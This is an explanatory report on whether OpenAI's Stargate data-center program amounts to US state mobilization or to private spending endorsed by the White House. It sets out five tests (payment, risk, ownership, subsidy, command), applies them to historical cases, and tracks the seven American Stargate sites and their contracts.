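# Is Stargate state mobilization or private spending with White House endorsement?

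## The White House announcement and the question it raised

Stargate is a program to build data centers for artificial intelligence in the United States, run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The companies pledged $500 billion. People have disagreed since about whether a corporate pledge announced by a president is a government project. The answer matters most to those who compare real events with forecasts of very fast AI progress, because many such forecasts assume that governments will at some point put their own money and authority behind AI.

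### What the companies announced

OpenAI and SoftBank set out the terms that day in a joint statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). Stargate was to be a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure in the United States and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The infrastructure was for OpenAI, and the partners named no other AI developer as a customer.

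Four investors were to supply the first equity, money in return for ownership: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm that the government of Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 and owns. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. The technology partners were Arm, Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI. Nolan (2025) reported in *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?* that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider on the same day but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go to another provider if Microsoft could not meet its needs.

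The $500 billion commitment was looser than it sounded. The partners wrote that they were still looking at sites "as we finalize definitive agreements", so the contracts were unfinished. SoftBank's copy of the announcement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), ends with the standard legal warning that actual results may differ materially from forward-looking statements. Trump described the investment more firmly. In the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), he says the company will invest "at least" $500 billion, but Son calls $500 billion a goal a few minutes later. Within hours, Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, claimed that the partners did not have the money, and Altman told him he was wrong.

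It was unclear whether the $500 billion included Son's earlier pledge. Son said at the announcement that he had promised Trump $100 billion of investment the month before, that Trump had asked for $200 billion, and that he had now come back with $500 billion. By his account, Stargate replaced the earlier pledge, but Trump described it as an addition to a separate pledge of $100 to $200 billion from Son. Anyone adding up the AI spending announced that week could therefore count $100 billion or more twice.

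### What Trump offered

Trump mostly offered help with electricity and permission to build. He said he would "help a lot through emergency declarations" and that the government would make it easy for the companies to generate power at their own sites. A reporter asked whether he would rescind an order from President Joe Biden that opened federal land to data centers. Trump said no, and that he would like to see federal lands opened up. The order, which Biden signed a week before leaving office, was meant to lease Defense and Energy department sites for very large data centers and new clean power plants, according to Just Security's *What Just Happened*. Trump issued his own executive orders on the subject later.

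Trump announced no appropriation (money that Congress votes), loan, guarantee, federal purchase of computing or ownership stake. He also didn't direct the companies where to build, and remarked that they were choosing their own locations. The absence of a stake is telling because he raised the idea of public ownership minutes later. Asked about the sale of the video app TikTok, he suggested that a buyer should give half of it to the United States in exchange for a federal permit, and he put the idea to Ellison in front of the press. He asked for nothing similar from Stargate. His remarks are good evidence of what the government committed that day, though they can't rule out later commitments.

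The executives credited Trump with much more than permits. Son said they would not have decided on the project "unless you won", Ellison called it impossible without the President, and Altman said much the same. Taken literally, these are claims about additionality, the share of spending that would not have happened without the government's action. For the first site, the claim is hard to believe. Ellison said that ten buildings were already under construction in Abilene, Texas, and that an expansion to twenty was planned. Nover, in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*, noted that work there had been under way since the previous summer, under Biden. The article also quoted Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who saw the event mainly as a way to brand the project with "the White House imprimatur". The name also predated the announcement, as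 the technology news site The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data center project, including a supercomputer called Stargate, for 2028.

None of this shows what would have happened to the other sites and the rest of the $500 billion under a different president. The executives' thanks are weak evidence either way, because they were speaking at the White House and had every reason to give the president generous credit.

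### One event, two descriptions

Most news outlets called the money private. KSL ran a Reuters report headlined *Trump announces private-sector $500B investment in AI infrastructure*, and Nolan wrote of an initial $100 billion "of private capital". But in the Australian outlet The Nightly, Shrivell's *US President announces $US500b for AI infrastructure project ‘Stargate’ with tech companies* opened by calling it one of the biggest US government investments in history, called it a private sector investment in the next paragraph, and later referred to Trump's plans to "add" up to $500 billion. Shrivell identified no federal money. Enough readers were confused that the cable channel NewsNation ran an explainer titled *No, the government is not giving Chat GPT $500 billion*.

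Research papers now disagree on this question too. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Stargate as backed by technology giants and endorsed by Trump. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies it under national sovereign AI programs, lists the US government as a collaborator alongside OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and ranks it as the most ambitious "sovereign compute investment" so far. The same list includes a Saudi company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and a $1.5 billion Japanese allocation for AI chips. States put money into both. The January 2025 statement names no US government body as a partner or funder of Stargate, so the 2025 paper's description is the accurate one on the announced terms.

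Not all of the funding is private, though, because MGX belongs to a foreign government. Its share is state capital, which fits neither "US government" nor "private."

### What the money buys

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Builders and analysts usually state its size in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power, roughly the average draw of the city of Seattle. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI, calls power the most important metric to watch, because the supply of electricity largely determines where companies can build. One cabinet of 72 Nvidia processors, a little over two meters tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Outsiders can't count the chips inside a building, but they can estimate how much electricity the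 site can use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, buildings and electrical equipment. The cost per gigawatt of the whole facility's power is closer to $30 billion, because cooling and other overheads use part of the supply. Confusing the two measures can throw a comparison off by almost half. Newer hardware costs more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems by Young Liu, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. At the quoted price of about $9.1 million each, the racks alone would cost about $32 billion.

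At $30 to $44 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would buy 11 to 17 gigawatts. The bank Morgan Stanley estimated 15 at the time, a figure Nover cited. Epoch AI put the full cost of Abilene, the site already under construction in January 2025, at $32 billion for about one gigawatt, or around 6% of the $500 billion. By November 2026, Abilene had roughly 0.82 gigawatts of server power in operation and ranked third in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The ranking is approximate, since Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

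A data center continues to cost money after it opens. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* puts the yearly cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion, including electricity, staff and upkeep, plus the purchase price of buildings and chips spread over their working lives. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. Whoever has promised to cover these costs carries much of the project's risk.

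### Why a tally needs to know whose money it is

A takeoff scenario is a forecast or story of how AI might go from today's systems to far more capable ones, often within a few years. Scenarios measure this change from different starting points. In researcher Tom Davidson's economic model, summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within 2027.

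Some people keep a running tally that compares real events and spending with what a scenario assumed. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project does this. The group writes down a concrete trajectory, later checks whether the world is roughly following it, estimates how fast reality is moving by comparison, and adjusts the forecast. The paper found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That pace, adjusted for slower growth in computing and staff, moved the forecast takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Because people revise their expectations based on these tallies, a wrong entry makes those expectations less accurate.

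Misclassifying Stargate could also distort a tally of AI predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It grades his prediction that capital spending would accelerate toward the trillion-dollar scale "on track (exceeded)". He also predicted that the US government would launch a formal project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. The scorecard grades that prediction "open" because no such project existed by mid-2026. As private spending, Stargate adds to a trend that had already exceeded the first forecast. If it were counted as a government program, it would support the second, and a reader could conclude that Washington had begun to act as Aschenbrenner predicted when the evidence only showed that investors were willing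 to spend.

The size of the pledge doesn't settle whether Stargate is state mobilization or private spending. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses three features to describe what people mean by such a project: the US government initiates it, private computing resources are consolidated, and investment reaches a share of national output like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at their peaks. The $500 billion pledge is relevant only to the third, and private companies can spend that much without a government order. The source of the money also affects how long a boom is likely to last, because lenders and shareholders tend to pull back when returns disappoint, while a government that regards AI as a security matter may keep paying.

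A single verdict on the whole $500 billion would hide differences between Stargate's parts and changes over time, so the question is which parts, if any, are state mobilization, and at what date. State mobilization means a government using its money, ownership or powers of command to move resources into AI on a scale the market would not have chosen. Endorsement means public backing from a government that commits no money, takes no risk and gives no orders. On 21 January 2025, the federal government offered endorsement and a still indefinite promise of help with power and permits. Both Stargate and the government's part in it have changed since. Separate contracts under the Stargate name replaced the planned joint company, and one of the later sites, in Pike County, Ohio, combines federal land, power funded by Japan under a trade deal and a private lease to OpenAI.

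## Deciding what counts as state mobilization

People already call the AI building boom a "mobilization", often without meaning that a government is behind it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, counts the boom among "the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history". Its main example is the $670 billion that America's biggest technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. That money comes from company budgets. A tally needs a stricter standard, which should start from the scenarios because they differ greatly in what the state would have to do.

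### What each scenario needs from the state

Tom Davidson's model has no government in it. In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, his best guess is that the step from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them requires 10,000 times as much "effective compute" in the largest training run, where

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent on computation.

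A training run can grow because researchers find better algorithms, chips get cheaper, or somebody spends more. These three factors multiply, so their growth rates add.

In Davidson's model, spending grows faster after "wake up", when companies and other actors realize how valuable AI could be. He places this at the point where AI could automate 6% of tasks, though a footnote in his report gives 3%. After wake up, the labor and capital going into hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labor going into software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples every year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles about every three years. In a simple version of the calculation, crossing the gap takes about eight years with rising human investment alone. Once Davidson includes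 AI's own contribution to research and varies his assumptions, the median is about three years.

These results would be the same whether SoftBank or the Treasury spent the money, provided it bought the same chips on the same day. Davidson notes that the money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, and that he modeled neither in detail. He lists as a limitation that the model doesn't account for actors' incentives, and he calls his investment assumptions "hacky". He did base the growth of chip spending partly on how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime, and the growth of hardware research partly on American defense and space research after the Second World War. But he used those cases only as evidence of how fast an industry can grow when demand jumps.

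*Takeoff speeds update* adds recent evidence to Davidson's model and brings full automation forward from around 2040 to around 2030. It calls the period that begins at wake-up "crunch time". A sudden rise in AI investment would suggest that crunch time has begun, so here too Stargate is relevant evidence whether the money is public or private.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come together, with Washington "at the helm". Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built at record speed.

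His reasons are mostly about security and authority. He thinks that startups can't protect their models from Chinese espionage, that no CEO should command a technology with decisive military power, and that competing companies would neglect safety in a race. He expects the federal government to act late and then suddenly, as it did in 2020, when within weeks Congress went from near indifference about Covid to appropriating more than 10% of GDP. The trigger this time could be a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs.

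Aschenbrenner doesn't think the Project requires literal nationalization. The labs could have the same relationship with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or join the cloud companies and the government in a joint venture that is "functionally" a project of the national security state. A test based only on share ownership would therefore miss the Project in the form he thinks most likely. Spending on Stargate's scale also can't show on its own that the Project has started, because his scenario predicts such spending on the way to a government project. He expects companies to train models on clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, and he treats this as one of the developments that finally get Washington's attention.

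*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the American state gains control without paying for much. The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, has computing equipment worth $200 billion by the end of 2026 and needs six gigawatts to run it. The scenario describes no federal program to build any of this, though the Pentagon does buy more from OpenBrain in late 2026, for cyber operations, data analysis and research.

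The government then gains control over OpenBrain in steps. Officials raise the idea of nationalizing the company in February 2027, but advisers from the technology industry warn the President against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds security requirements to the Pentagon contract. After Chinese spies steal a model, military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team. By August the government is wiretapping employees and has a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production, to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. In October it sets up a joint management committee that includes government employees. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after the staff protest.

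That contingency plan would matter even in Davidson's model. It would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5. If the company's largest training run grew in proportion, the jump would equal nearly a year of the growth that Davidson assumes for that share after wake-up. An order to pool existing computers can thus speed up a takeoff without any new construction, and a tally of construction budgets alone would leave it out.

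In *AI 2027*, China's leadership takes a different path from the US government. It begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, brings the best researchers into a collective led by one company, and sends more than 80% of new chips to a single zone beside a nuclear plant. Anyone comparing real events with the scenario therefore needs to assess the two governments separately.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts since *AI 2027* have mostly been about dates. A note added to that scenario in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The project published further timeline updates in April and August 2026. It returned to the role of the state in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026)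 describes the core of the plan as a verified slowdown, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly and in the open. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin" in *Introducing Plan A*.

*AI 2040* is a recommendation, so events can't confirm it as they could a forecast. It is still useful here because it describes extensive state control that holds resources back from AI. A government can exert control without mobilizing resources, so a tally has to record whether the government is directing them toward AI or away from it.

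Other writers expect the government to take control gradually. *Soft Nationalization* argues that talk of a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding. It predicts that the US government will adopt one policy measure after another as its security worries grow, and nationalize the labs outright only as a last resort. Gradual control is harder to score than a takeover because there may be no single date when private AI becomes public.

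The term "soft nationalization" is used inconsistently. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies it to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and uses "hard" nationalization for full ownership. Another account counts mandatory security clearances at AI labs as a lever of soft nationalization, but they wouldn't meet R Street's definition. It is safer to record what the government did than which kind of nationalization someone called it.

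For a tally, the important distinction is between fast spending and state control. Davidson's model and the computing build-up in *AI 2027* require only fast spending, while Aschenbrenner's Project, the later months of *AI 2027* and the soft nationalization account require a government to act.

### Five tests

A government can move resources by paying, taking on risk, owning, giving things away or issuing orders. Statisticians and trade lawyers have long had rules for deciding when a toll road belongs to the state or when cheap land is a subsidy. Those rules are useful here because nobody wrote them with a view about AI, but they were written for other purposes, so the cutoffs below are adaptations. Each test applies to one part of a program, on one date, and to one government. MGX's money in Stargate, for example, is a payment by Abu Dhabi, so it is not evidence of mobilization by Washington.

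The test of who pays comes from Aschenbrenner's prediction about Congress. It should measure outlays, the money a government actually pays out, because agencies can take years to spend an appropriation and sometimes never do. Loans are harder to count because, under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the US budget records a loan's expected lifetime cost to the government, after subtracting what the government expects to get back. A $10 billion loan with an expected loss of 5% is recorded as costing about $500 million, yet the borrower has $10 billion to build with. A tally should include both the $10 billion the state moved and the $500 million it expects to lose.

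A project passes this test if government money, including loans, covers more than half of its capital cost, or if the government buys more than half of its computing. It partly passes if the government's share is smaller but still substantial, and fails if the government pays nothing or buys only what an ordinary customer might. The 50% threshold is a judgment, so the report should note any result close to it.

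The best model for judging who bears the losses is a rule that Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, adopted in 2004 for public-private partnerships. These are long contracts under which a company builds and runs something like a hospital or a road for a government. Eurostat keeps the asset off the government's books only if the company bears the construction risk (delays and cost overruns) and either the availability risk (the facility doesn't deliver the promised service) or the demand risk (fewer people use it than expected). Under later guidance, the asset also counts as the government's if public financing and guarantees cover most of the capital cost.

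The rule carries over to data centers fairly well. Construction can run late, a site can suffer outages, and the tenant can stop needing the computing or stop paying for it. Demand risk probably matters most, since computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of a typical site's cost and loses value quickly. A project passes if the government would bear most of the loss from failed construction or a tenant's departure. It partly passes if the government has promised to cover a minority of the loss, or only what remains after private investors have lost their money. It fails if shareholders, lenders and tenants would bear the whole loss. Lenders may believe that Washington would rescue a large AI company. That belief can make borrowing cheaper, but it isn't a legal promise, so it belongs in a note beside a failing score.

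Ownership needs a broader test than counting shares. The System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring economies, defines control of a corporation as the ability to determine its general policy. The 2008 edition lists eight signs that a government has it:

- a majority of the votes
- control of the board
- the power to appoint and remove key personnel
- control of key committees
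- a "golden share", which lets a small shareholder block major decisions
- regulation tight enough to dictate how the company does business
- dominance as a customer
- unusually strict conditions attached to government loans or guarantees

One strong sign of state mobilization can be enough, and so can several weaker ones together. Ordinary regulation of a whole industry doesn't count, even when it is heavy.

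On this test, a project passes if the government owns the facility or can set the policy of the company that runs it. A minority stake with special rights passes partially, as does federal ownership of the land under a private building. A stake that gives the government no influence fails, as does one that officials have only discussed. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, relays reports that senior Trump administration officials discussed taking equity in major AI companies, and that Sam Altman floated the idea of OpenAI giving the government shares voluntarily. If the government did acquire shares, the score would depend on the rights attached to them.

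The World Trade Organization's subsidy agreement provides the test of who confers a benefit. Under the agreement, a subsidy is a financial contribution from a government that leaves the recipient better off than it would have been on market terms. The agreement also covers income and price support, which matters less here. Financial contributions include grants, loans, equity, guarantees, taxes the government would otherwise collect, and goods or services it provides, apart from general infrastructure. They also count when a government directs a private body to make them. The benefit is the difference between what the recipient paid and what the market would have charged, so leasing federal land at market rent confers none.

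The agreement also has a criterion for whether a subsidy is specific to certain companies or industries. A project passes this test if it gets specific and substantial help on better than market terms. It partly passes if the help is open to businesses generally, or if nobody can establish the market price. It fails if it pays the full price, or if all it gets is a faster permit. A permit may be very valuable to a developer, but the government transfers nothing of its own by granting it. Only this test captures tax breaks, which never appear as outlays. It also overlaps with the other tests. For example, a cheap loan guarantee is both a benefit and a risk the government has taken on, so a tally of dollar values should count it once.

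The last test is whether the government is in command, and the standard comes from the scenarios. In *AI 2027*, the government tells a company what to do with its computers and plans to take computers from other companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the executive branch might compel companies to accept contracts and control the supply of computing, with a result similar to nationalization but without a change of ownership. A project passes if a binding government order determines what gets built, where, for whom or with what priority. Conditions that a company accepts in return for aid count as a partial pass, as do informal requests from officials with leverage over it. General regulation, encouragement and permission to do what the company already wanted to do fail.

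An assessment of state mobilization should record whether the government is restraining a company or claiming its capacity. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, not to widen access to its Mythos model. The White House apparently feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. Acting on the first concern is restraint. Acting on the second comes closer to claiming scarce capacity, as wartime governments do, but a request is still only partial evidence of mobilization.

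### Two historical cases

The Defense Plant Corporation illustrates how these tests apply to an undisputed mobilization. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, created it in August 1940, when the United States was rearming and manufacturers were reluctant to build arms factories that might stand idle after the emergency. The corporation paid for the factories and owned them, and private companies ran them under lease. Ford ran the Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan this way. The rent was often a dollar a year when the output went to the military, and the companies commonly had an option to buy the plant later.

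The government paid for the plants and bore the risk, because a company that didn't want its plant after the war could leave it with the government. The Geneva steelworks in Utah cost about $200 million to build, and U.S. Steel, which had run it during the war, bought it in 1946 for roughly a quarter of that. Taxpayers covered the difference, though not all of it was wasted, since the plant had served its wartime purpose.

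The evidence of benefit is weak. Companies leased factories for a dollar a year, but the government was also their customer, and a company with no plant to pay for could charge it less for bombers. Much of the subsidy therefore returned to the government through lower prices. The clearer benefits came later, when companies bought plants cheaply. The evidence of command is only partial at first, because companies signed the early leases voluntarily. By early 1942, though, the War Production Board was issuing binding orders on what industry could make and had stopped the production of civilian cars.

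The Pacific railroads are a harder case, and closer to the arguments about Stargate. Under acts of 1862 and 1864, two companies with private shareholders, the Union Pacific and the Central Pacific, built the line that joined California to the eastern network in 1869. The government lent them between $16,000 and $48,000 of its own bonds per mile, depending on the terrain, and the companies sold the bonds to raise cash. It also gave them ten square miles of land per mile of track at first, and twenty after 1864.

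Federal loans did not cover most of the cost. The 1864 act let the companies borrow an equal amount from private lenders, who would be repaid before the government, and the companies could also sell shares, so the result on payment is partial. The result on losses is also partial. Repaying private lenders first exposed the government to losses, but it handed over its bonds only as the companies finished sections of track, so the companies bore much of the construction risk. The government recovered most of the principal and interest after decades of disputes, but nobody could have counted on that in 1864, and the risk should be scored as it stood when the government took it on.

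The Union Pacific does not meet the ownership test. Under the 1864 act, the President appointed five of its twenty directors, enough to watch the company but not to run it. The railroad project meets the command test only in part, because Congress fixed the track gauge and set a completion deadline, but the companies had accepted those terms in exchange for the aid.

| Test | Defense Plant Corporation | Pacific railroads |
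|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Pass | Partial |
| Who bears the loss | Pass | Partial |
| Who owns and controls | Pass for the factories, fail for the companies running them | Fail |
| Who confers a benefit | Partial during the war | Pass |
| Who commands | Partial in 1940, pass by 1942 | Partial |

### What to do when the tests disagree

The railroads do best on the test where the wartime factories do worst, and adding up points across the tests is a poor way to resolve such disagreements. With one point for a pass and half a point for a partial result, the railroads score 2.5 out of 5. The order that stopped civilian car production scores only 1, because the government didn't pay for, insure, own or give away anything. Yet that order is one of the clearest acts of state mobilization in American history, and it is much closer to what *AI 2027* describes than a land grant is.

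A tally should therefore list the five results separately, each with its date, government and part of the program, so that readers can use the ones relevant to a given scenario. Davidson's model depends on none of them, so for that model the tally should record the money spent and the computing bought. Aschenbrenner's Project must pass the tests for both payment and command, since he predicts that Congress will provide trillions and the government will be in charge. For the American side of *AI 2027*, the relevant test is command. Soft nationalization would produce partial results on command and ownership that accumulate over several years, so a steady series of them would be much stronger evidence than a single one, which is weak.

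The five tests establish what the government did, but measuring additionality, or how much would not have happened without the government, requires other evidence. For readers who want a single label, a reasonable rule is to call something state mobilization if it passes at least one test, the government is pushing toward more AI, and there is good evidence of additionality. If it fails all five tests, it is endorsement at most. If it passes a test but misses either of the other conditions, it is private spending with state support. Where nobody knows what the market would have done, the entry should include that uncertainty.

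Both historical cases count as mobilization under this rule if we replace AI with rearmament or railroads. Manufacturers had been unwilling to build the arms factories at their own risk. The Union Pacific struggled to raise private money on the 1862 terms, so Congress made them more generous two years later. Neither private ownership nor a mostly private budget therefore disqualifies a project. But the railroads count only because there is evidence of what investors would and wouldn't fund, and comparable evidence is much harder to find for a data center when investors are already eager to build.

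Under the terms announced on 21 January 2025, Stargate meets none of the five tests for state mobilization by the federal government. The announcement isn't enough to judge the payment test for Abu Dhabi, because the partners didn't disclose how much of the money would come from MGX.

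## Fixing what is being counted

Each of the five tests applies to one part of a program on one date, so anyone applying them to Stargate first needs a list of its parts. Since January 2025, people have used the name for the joint company that the partners announced at the White House, for OpenAI's computing plans in general, and for a series of contracts, each between OpenAI and one partner. The partners never got the joint company running, and in its general sense the name can cover almost anything OpenAI rents. That leaves the contracts and the buildings they pay for as the parts to count.

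### What became of the joint company

In March 2025, Larry Ellison told investors that Oracle had not yet signed a Stargate contract but expected a large one "fairly soon", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle yet to sign Stargate contract*. Three months later, an analyst asked whether Oracle's growth forecast included Stargate. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, replied, "Stargate is not formed yet" (*Earnings call transcript*, 2025). She added that Oracle had some business with OpenAI, though the amounts were still small.

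By July the venture had not closed a deal for a single data center, and it had cut its plans for the year to one small site, probably in Ohio. Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI was using the Stargate name for two Texas sites, in Abilene and Denton, that didn't involve SoftBank, even though SoftBank held the trademark.

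The Information reported in February 2026 that Stargate had no staff, and that people in the industry joked that it was less a master plan than a "vibe". *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, The Decoder's summary of the investigation, reports that the joint venture was not developing any data centers and that the partners had been arguing since the previous summer over who was responsible for what and how to structure the collaboration. OpenAI tried to build data centers on its own, but lenders wouldn't finance them, so it went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. Executives had also floated turning Stargate into a separate construction company, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*.

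The agreement with SoftBank over a site in Milam County, Texas, shows what replaced the joint company. SoftBank's energy subsidiary, SB Energy, develops and owns the project, while OpenAI controls the design. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate*, a data center directory entry, lists an OpenAI affiliate as holding 15-year leases on both buildings. OpenAI is therefore SoftBank's tenant at Milam, rather than a fellow shareholder in one company as the January 2025 plan intended.

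Several outlets repeated the February account. Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*, in the Taiwanese technology paper Digitimes, described a partnership in gridlock. These reports all relied on The Information and its anonymous sources, so they add no independent confirmation. The Financial Times provided some in spring 2026, when it found that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture, according to a summary in Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI told the newspaper that Stargate was an "umbrella for our compute strategy". Together with Catz's answer, this leaves little doubt that the January 2025 company never became a working business.

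The companies give a much more positive account. In a joint release that SoftBank (2025) published in September, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank described Stargate as "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" and said it was ahead of schedule. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), posted in April, announced that OpenAI had already passed its goal of 10 gigawatts and had added more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days. OpenAI also wrote that partnership structures "may evolve". Neither document claims that the partners formed the joint company, so that company could have stalled while OpenAI found other ways to get data centers built.

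The stated goal changed over time. In January 2025 a new company intended to *invest* $500 billion. By September the partners were *securing* a commitment of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts, and in April 2026 OpenAI described the original commitment as securing 10 gigawatts by 2029, with no dollar amount. A company can secure capacity by leasing a building that someone else pays for. OpenAI also didn't break down its total by site or supplier. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI missed a target of 10 gigawatts through SoftBank and Oracle by the end of 2025, but its total could still have passed 10 gigawatts four months later if it includes other suppliers.

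### The seven American sites

Buildings are easier to check. Epoch AI's April survey, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), found seven US sites with over 9 gigawatts of planned capacity in total and some work under way at each. The table below updates the survey from Epoch AI's newer pages on individual sites: *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* from November, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* from September, and *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* from July. Oracle owns or will own the computing hardware at five of the sites, and SoftBank at the other two, Milam and Lordstown.

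| Site | Developer | Planned power (GW) | Work began | Latest known state | Completion expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 | Spring 2024 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026, the other two probably running by November | Probably complete |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 | Summer 2025 | Steel frames going up for three of ten buildings in April 2026, nothing online in July | Late 2028 |
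| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | 2.2 | Late 2025 | Foundations in early 2026, still under construction in September | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 | Summer 2025 | Frame and roof of first building in March 2026, nothing online in July | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 | Early 2026 | Foundations in February 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 | Late 2025 | Foundations in March 2026 | Late 2028 |
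| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Under 0.3 | Late 2025 | Some land cleared by February 2026 | Unknown |

These capacities are for the whole facility, including cooling and lighting. Epoch AI puts total power 20 to 50% above the power that reaches the computers, and companies quote either figure. For example, Vantage advertises Shackelford at 1.4 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to about 2.0 gigawatts for the whole campus.

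Abilene, the only site operating by the fall of 2026, predates the announcement. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing there to 31 May 2024. The other six sites came afterwards, and the three companies say they picked the September 2025 sites from more than 300 proposals in over 30 states.

Even the figures for Abilene are partly inference. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts of computing power. Epoch AI's current total of 824 megawatts adds two more buildings, which it assumes took as long to finish as an earlier one. This kind of inference has been wrong before. The April survey listed four buildings as operating, but Oracle wrote the same month that 200 megawatts were running, the capacity of only two buildings, and Epoch AI revised its timeline. Satellite images can show finished roofs and cooling units, but not whether the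 computers inside are switched on.

Company timetables have been even less reliable. In September 2025 the partners wrote that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI could see no large-scale data center construction there, and it describes the site as mainly a factory for AI servers. The town has since banned future data centers. The partners also expected that Lordstown and Milam could together reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Epoch AI now expects Milam to be fully running only at the end of 2028, a deliberately cautious estimate because data centers are more often late than early.

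### Announced, contracted, financed and spent

Money for a data center can be at four stages, and headlines rarely make the stage clear. *Announced* money, like the $500 billion, is an intention, which can be dropped without breaking a promise. The September 2025 release listed a potential 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene among the sites that could together deliver over 5.5 gigawatts. OpenAI later dropped the expansion, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900-megawatt site with the same developer. Anyone who counted the expansion under Stargate in 2025 and Microsoft's site in 2026 may have counted much of the same project twice.

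Money is *contracted* once somebody has a legal obligation to pay it. The largest Stargate contract is Oracle and OpenAI's July 2025 agreement for "up to" 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. The companies value it at more than $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year, but Bisnow reported in July that OpenAI would pay more than $30 billion a year. Both figures are minimums, and payments could rise as buildings open, but the gap is wide enough to treat the contract's value as approximate.

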